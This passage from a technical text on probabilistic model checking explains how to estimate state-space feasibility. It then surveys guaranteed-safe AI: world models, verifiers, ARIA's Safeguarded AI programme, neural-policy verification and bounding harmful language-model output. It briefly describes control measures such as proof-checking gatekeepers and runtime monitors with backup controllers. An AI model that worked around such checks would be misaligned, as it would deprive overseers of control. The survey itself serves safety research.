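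The growth remains exponential. In another of their examples, each component has three states, so a hundredfold speedup pays for about four more components.

### Estimating feasibility in advance

Hensel and colleagues list three possible outcomes of model checking: the property holds, the property is violated, or the checker runs out of time or memory. Users can often predict the third outcome before building the full model by following the steps below.

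1. Multiply the numbers of values that the variables can take. This gives an upper limit on the number of states. PRISM's developers recommend narrowing unnecessarily wide ranges, and replacing any variable that is a function of others with a formula, which adds no states. Clocks deserve particular attention. The wireless network model has billions of states because it measures transmissions of up to 15,717 microseconds in steps of one microsecond. In a continuous-time chain, imitating a fixed delay with 1,000 exponential phases multiplies the number of states by about 1,000.
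2. Estimate the transitions per state. If one component moves at a time, their number grows roughly in proportion to the number of components. If all components make random moves at once, it grows exponentially.
3. Calculate the memory from 12 bytes per transition and 16 per state, and allow three to four times as much for an explicit engine.
4. Build the smallest sensible version and add components one at a time. For each size, record the numbers of states, transitions and diagram nodes, the memory, the number of rounds, and the separate times for building and computing. Try all of PRISM's engines, since the memory that decision diagrams need is hard to predict.
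5. Extrapolate. Suppose the version with five components has 400,000 states, each further component multiplies this by ten, and a state takes 250 bytes. A machine with 64 GB then has room for seven components, which need 10 GB, but not for eight, which need 100 GB.

The small versions also show which limit the full model will reach first. If each added component multiplies both the states and the diagram nodes, every engine will run out of memory, and the user will need a smaller model, or disk storage if the model splits into small partitions. If only the states multiply, the signs of diagram growth described earlier show whether a symbolic engine can handle the full model. If the number of rounds multiplies, convergence will stall, and policy iteration or another algorithm will help more than extra memory.

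Interval iteration makes stalled convergence easy to measure. If the gap between its lower and upper bounds shrinks by only 1% in 1,000 rounds, reducing it from 1 to $10^{-6}$ at that rate takes about 1.4 million rounds. Multiplying this by the time per round gives an estimated running time, which helps the user decide whether to wait.

A larger server may be enough if the full model needs ten times the available memory. If it needs a million times as much, the user has to change the model or the method, for example by counting identical components instead of tracking each one, or by exploring only the states that runs are likely to reach.

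## World models for AI safety claims

Some researchers want to certify advanced AI systems with this kind of analysis. The model would have to cover everything the system's actions might affect, which could include power grids, laboratories and people, so it would be far larger than any model in the previous section.

### The guaranteed-safe AI proposal

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that testing alone can't give strong assurance about powerful AI systems. Testers may miss a dangerous behaviour, and the situations a system meets in use differ from those in the tests. They propose three components:

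- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier shows, with a proof or a numerical bound, how far the AI system meets the specification in the world model.

If the world model is a Markov decision process, the AI system is the policy. The specification can then be a PCTL formula, for example one that limits the probability of ever reaching a harmful state.

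The verifier supplies the probability bounds. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, and consider only levels 8 to 10 strong enough. The levels up to 7 use increasingly thorough testing. At level 8, the tester also knows how much of the state space the tests have covered after a given time. Level 9 requires a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 adds a proof that people can read and check. Interval iteration meets the level 9 requirement, but plain value iteration does not.

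The world model must include every future effect that matters to the specification. People are especially hard to predict, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing their possible behaviours without probabilities and requiring the bound to hold for all of them. An MDP treats an unknown environment in the same way. Allowing too many behaviours can make the bound useless, however. If the model lets pedestrians jump in front of a car at any moment, no way of driving is safe. The modeller therefore has to exclude some behaviours by assuming that people won't do them.

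The proposed applications differ greatly in difficulty. Verifying that an AI system has translated a program correctly into another language requires a world model of only the permitted inputs and an attacker's abilities. Another proposed application, an AI system that stabilises the climate, would need a model of how the climate responds to interventions.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme based on these ideas. It began in 2024 under Dalrymple and runs until the end of 2027. The original plan was to train specialised AI systems to produce models and proofs, and to demonstrate the results on physical systems such as energy grids. ARIA also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks such proofs.

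ARIA has since changed course twice. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme cancelled its machine-learning part because general-purpose models had improved so fast that they would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million set aside for the machine-learning work went into software tools for modelling and proof. The programme then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems.

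Nora Ammann has taken over as director, and Dalrymple is now a technical adviser. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has also become less likely. The first applications are now in cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight projects, with £22 million in total, that test whether AI can help prove that production-grade software and hardware are secure.

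The programme's next demonstrations will therefore reveal more about AI-assisted proof than about probability bounds for a physical world model. Work on such bounds continues in the theory part, for which ARIA's *Funded projects* lists active projects on stochastic modelling and on certifying AI agents.

### Checking neural-network policies

So far, researchers have checked small neural networks in small simulated worlds. Bacci and Parker trained networks with three layers of 64 neurons to balance a pole, either on a fixed pivot or on a moving cart. They imitated a hardware fault by assuming that each action is carried out twice with probability 0.2.

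The tool covers the possible starting states with boxes. It splits each box into parts where the network always picks the same action, and for each part it computes new boxes that contain every possible next state. The boxes become the states of an MDP, and the MDP's choices represent the uncertainty about where the real state lies inside a box. The maximum failure probability of the MDP is therefore an upper bound on the real controller's failure probability.

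The MDP had up to about 225,000 states for the pivoting pole and 75,000 for the cart, and the analyses took roughly 50 and 30 minutes. For some starting states of the pivoting pole, the upper bound was 0. But these results cover only seven time steps, while a training episode could last 1,000.

*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) places no limit on the number of steps. Its policies stack blocks, solve sliding-tile puzzles or deliver packages, in models with far too many states to list. Predicate abstraction groups states by whether they satisfy certain conditions, such as $x + y \le 1$. The paper's tool starts with only the condition that defines an unsafe state. It computes the maximum failure probability of the grouped model and examines the runs that cause it. If the original model could not produce these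 runs under the network's control, the tool adds conditions that rule them out and tries again.

The networks had two hidden layers of 16 to 64 neurons. With limits of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory, the tool brought the bounds to within 0.05 of each other on 16 of 32 instances. The table shows typical results.

| Task | Neurons per layer | Bounds on the failure probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
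| 4 blocks | 16 | 0.37 to 0.41 | 18 s |
| 4 blocks | 64 | 0.17 to 0.19 | 2.1 hours |
| 6 blocks | 32 | 0.27 to 0.30 | 4.0 hours |
| 8 blocks | 32 | 0.95 to 1 | 8.7 hours |
| Package delivery | 16 | 0.1 to 1 | reached a limit |

The lower bounds show that each of the 32 policies can fail with probability at least 0.1. The experiments therefore do not show whether the method could prove a failure probability as low as one in a million.

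Vinzent and colleagues also translated the networks into the input languages of Storm, PRISM and three other model checkers. These tools ran out of time or memory on every instance except one, which Storm's explicit engine solved in 180 seconds. The new method solved that instance in less than 80 seconds.

A model checker doesn't need the network in its input if the network can be queried for actions. Gross and Spieker, in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, query it in each state they reach, build the resulting Markov chain and pass it to Storm. This works for a network of any size, and one of theirs had 1,024 neurons per layer. For a climbing game with 40,960 states, the analysis took 1,313 seconds, nearly all of it spent building the chain. Storm took 0.4 seconds to build and check the game's full MDP, which has the same number of states but no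 network. The method also has to list every reachable state, so it would fail on the models of Vinzent and colleagues.

### Language models as Markov chains

*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) treats a language model as a Markov chain over text. A state is the prompt plus the tokens (words or parts of words) generated so far. Each transition adds one token, with the probability the language model gives it. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows $50{,}000^{10}$, or about $10^{47}$, sequences of ten tokens.

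They therefore keep only the most probable tokens in each state, stopping when the probabilities add up to a threshold $\alpha$ or when they have $k$ tokens. After $L$ tokens, at most $k^L$ sequences remain. All the discarded probability goes to a single state called "unknown".

If the limit of $k$ tokens never takes effect, the remaining sequences of $L$ tokens have a total probability of at least $\alpha^L$. For $\alpha = 0.99$, this lower bound is 0.90 after ten tokens but only 0.37 after a hundred. A sound upper bound on the probability of harmful text has to count the unknown state as harmful. To prove an upper bound of $10^{-6}$ for ten tokens, the tool would have to keep about $1 - 10^{-7}$ of the probability at every token.

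The chain also ends with the text. To judge what happens when someone acts on it, we would need a world model as well.

### The dispute over feasibility

Critics of the guaranteed-safe approach doubt that anyone could check a world-scale model, even in principle. Such a model would have far too many states and actions for a tool to query the network in each state. The tool would have to either stop early and leave some cases unchecked, or merge states, in which case the result would depend on how well it merged them.

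Dalrymple accepts much of this. He expects existing model-checking methods to scale badly, and he agrees that tools will have to group states and trade computing time against precision. But he maintains that these tools can still prove sound bounds in finite time for a model with infinitely many states. If the bounds are too loose, nobody approves the policy, so the project fails without causing a disaster. For tighter bounds, he relies on AI systems that search for proofs and on world models built from components, and he considers the framework for building such models the hard part.

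The evidence supports Dalrymple on soundness. A tool that merges states crudely into an interval MDP, or stops a partial exploration early, gives looser bounds, but the bounds are still correct.

The critics are right about precision for methods that work through the states individually. The largest numerical analyses in the previous section reached about $10^{10}$ states, while a world model with only 100 yes-or-no variables can have $10^{30}$ states. For the building with seven continuous variables, hours of computation gave a lower bound close to 0 and an upper bound close to 1.

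A proof doesn't have to check every state individually, though. Suppose a system has 30 queues of unresolved faults, each starting with one fault. Whenever a queue changes, it grows by one with probability 1/3 and shrinks by one with probability 2/3. An empty queue stays empty, and the system fails if any queue reaches 21 faults. An unknown environment determines which queue changes next. This model has $22^{30}$, or about $10^{40}$, combinations of queue lengths.

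Assign the number $2^{n-21}$ to a queue of length $n$, and add up these numbers for all the queues. When a queue changes, its expected new number is

$$\tfrac13 \cdot 2^{n+1-21} + \tfrac23 \cdot 2^{n-1-21} = 2^{n-21},$$

so the expected total stays the same. The total is at least 1 whenever the system has failed. This makes it an upper bound on the failure probability, by the test $B(u) \le u$ that optimistic value iteration applies to its guesses. The initial total is $30 \cdot 2^{-20}$, so the system fails with probability at most $2.9 \cdot 10^{-5}$, whatever the environment does. The true maximum is about half of this.

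Such a function is a certificate, and one line of algebra is enough to check it for all $10^{40}$ states. Ammann expects certificates to matter most for systems whose state spaces are too large for older techniques. An AI system would train a neural network to serve as the certificate, and a small, trusted program would check it.

The example is easy because the queues don't affect each other. If a long queue made the others grow with probability above 1/2, this certificate would no longer work, and a valid one would have to describe how the queues interact. The compositional methods described earlier have the same weakness, since they need components with few connections. Chips and communication protocols are often designed with this structure, but economies and ecosystems aren't designed to be easy to verify, so world models of them may not have it.

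AI-guided proof search has already worked on a large scale for software. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. This is good evidence that the verifier in Dalrymple's plan can be built. It is weaker evidence that the world model can be, because a processor's instructions are precisely defined and most of the world is not.

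Other critics object to the world model itself. They argue, for example, that nobody can simulate the human body well enough to prove a DNA sequence harmless. A narrower specification can avoid this problem. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesis machines that provably can't make certain pathogens. The proof requires a model of the machine and a list of sequences.

For broader specifications, they give three replies. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by an appropriate amount. This is true, but the guarantee may then be too weak to use.

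They also argue that an AI system could pose a serious danger only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case accurate world models must be possible. But an AI system needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, whereas a verifier has to bound the probability of everything that could go wrong.

Proponents of world models finally reply that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage, but claiming that a system fails at most once in a million runs requires far more accurate assumptions than claiming that it is safer than its predecessor.

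### Error in the world model

Sound methods limit computational error, the difference between a tool's answer and the true value in the model. A model checker can't detect model error, the difference between the model and the world, because it receives only the model.

Dalrymple and colleagues show how model error accumulates. Suppose the verifier has proved that a policy meets the specification for $n$ steps in the world model, and the world departs from the model with probability at most $\varepsilon$ in each step. The policy then meets the specification in the real world with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. The failure probability can therefore be as high as $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is close to $n\varepsilon$ when $n\varepsilon$ is small. For 10,000 steps, this gives:

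| Model error per step | Possible failure probability over 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.63 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.01 |
| $10^{-8}$ | 0.0001 |
| $10^{-10}$ | 0.000001 |

A claim that the system fails with probability at most $10^{-6}$ over 10,000 steps thus allows a model error of about $10^{-10}$ per step, assuming that the policy never fails in the model. If the policy fails in the model with probability $5 \cdot 10^{-7}$ over those steps, the allowed error halves to about $5 \cdot 10^{-11}$ per step.

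To show from observation, with 99% confidence, that departures have a probability below $10^{-10}$ per step, we need about 46 billion steps without a departure. At one step per second, this would take a single system about 1,460 years and a fleet of 10,000 about 53 days. We would also have to notice every departure, and conditions would have to stay the same throughout.

However, 46 billion steps make up 4.6 million runs of 10,000 steps each. If none of these runs fails, we can conclude directly, with the same confidence, that a run fails with probability below $10^{-6}$. Measuring the model error as a whole therefore takes as much data as testing the system without a world model.

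A world model can reduce the data needed if it combines separate evidence about different parts. Suppose a departure is dangerous only when two sensors are wrong in the same step, and each is wrong with probability $10^{-5}$. If their errors are independent, both are wrong with probability $10^{-10}$, and about 460,000 error-free steps per sensor are enough to support each sensor's figure with 99% confidence. Dalrymple and colleagues mention this kind of argument for self-driving cars that detect objects with several types of sensor. The argument depends on the errors being independent. If fog blinds both sensors once in a billion steps, the danger is ten times the permitted level, and separate tests of that length would almost certainly not reveal it.

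Some model errors do less harm than the formula $n\varepsilon$ suggests. For example, one of the fault queues reaches 21 with probability $4.8 \cdot 10^{-7}$. If the queue grows with probability 0.34 instead of 1/3, this rises only to $8.4 \cdot 10^{-7}$, because the queue still tends to shrink. An average run lasts three steps, so the formula allows an increase of up to 0.02. But if the modeller has overlooked an event that causes immediate failure with probability $10^{-6}$ per step, this adds about $3 \cdot 10^{-6}$, or about six times the original result. An interval around each estimated probability guards against the first kind of error, but not against events missing from the model.

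The AI system may also change the world that the data describe. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them. Dalrymple and colleagues and Ammann recommend monitors that compare observations with the model while the system is running, so that a backup controller can take over if the two no longer match. This helps if a mismatch is detected before it causes damage, but not if the first unexpected event is an accident.

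### Questions for judging a safety claim

Five questions help readers assess a claim that an AI system is safe with a certain probability. The last column gives the answers for Bacci and Parker's pivoting pole.

| Question | What to find out | Pivoting pole |
|---|---|---|
| Which model? | who or what produced it, and which data support its probabilities | equations of a standard simulator, with an assumed fault probability of 0.2 |
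| Which policies? | whether the bound covers one fixed AI system or later versions too, and whether it holds for every behaviour of the environment | one trained network in an environment that makes no choices |
| Which horizon? | how many steps or how much time the bound covers, compared with actual use | 7 steps |
| Which error? | whether the result is a sound bound or an estimate, and whether it includes model error | upper bounds on failure in the model, with no allowance for model error |
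| What was left out? | events, people and parts of the system that the model doesn't contain | sensor noise, outside forces and all faults except repeated actions |

The second question matters whenever a developer updates the AI system, since a bound for one network may not hold for a retrained one. A bound that holds for all policies remains valid after an update, but it is often too high to be useful.

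The last question is the hardest, because a list of omissions can be incomplete. One practical test is to collect accidents and near misses from similar systems and check whether the model contains a matching run for each one. If any of them has no matching run, the bound does not account for a kind of failure that has already happened.
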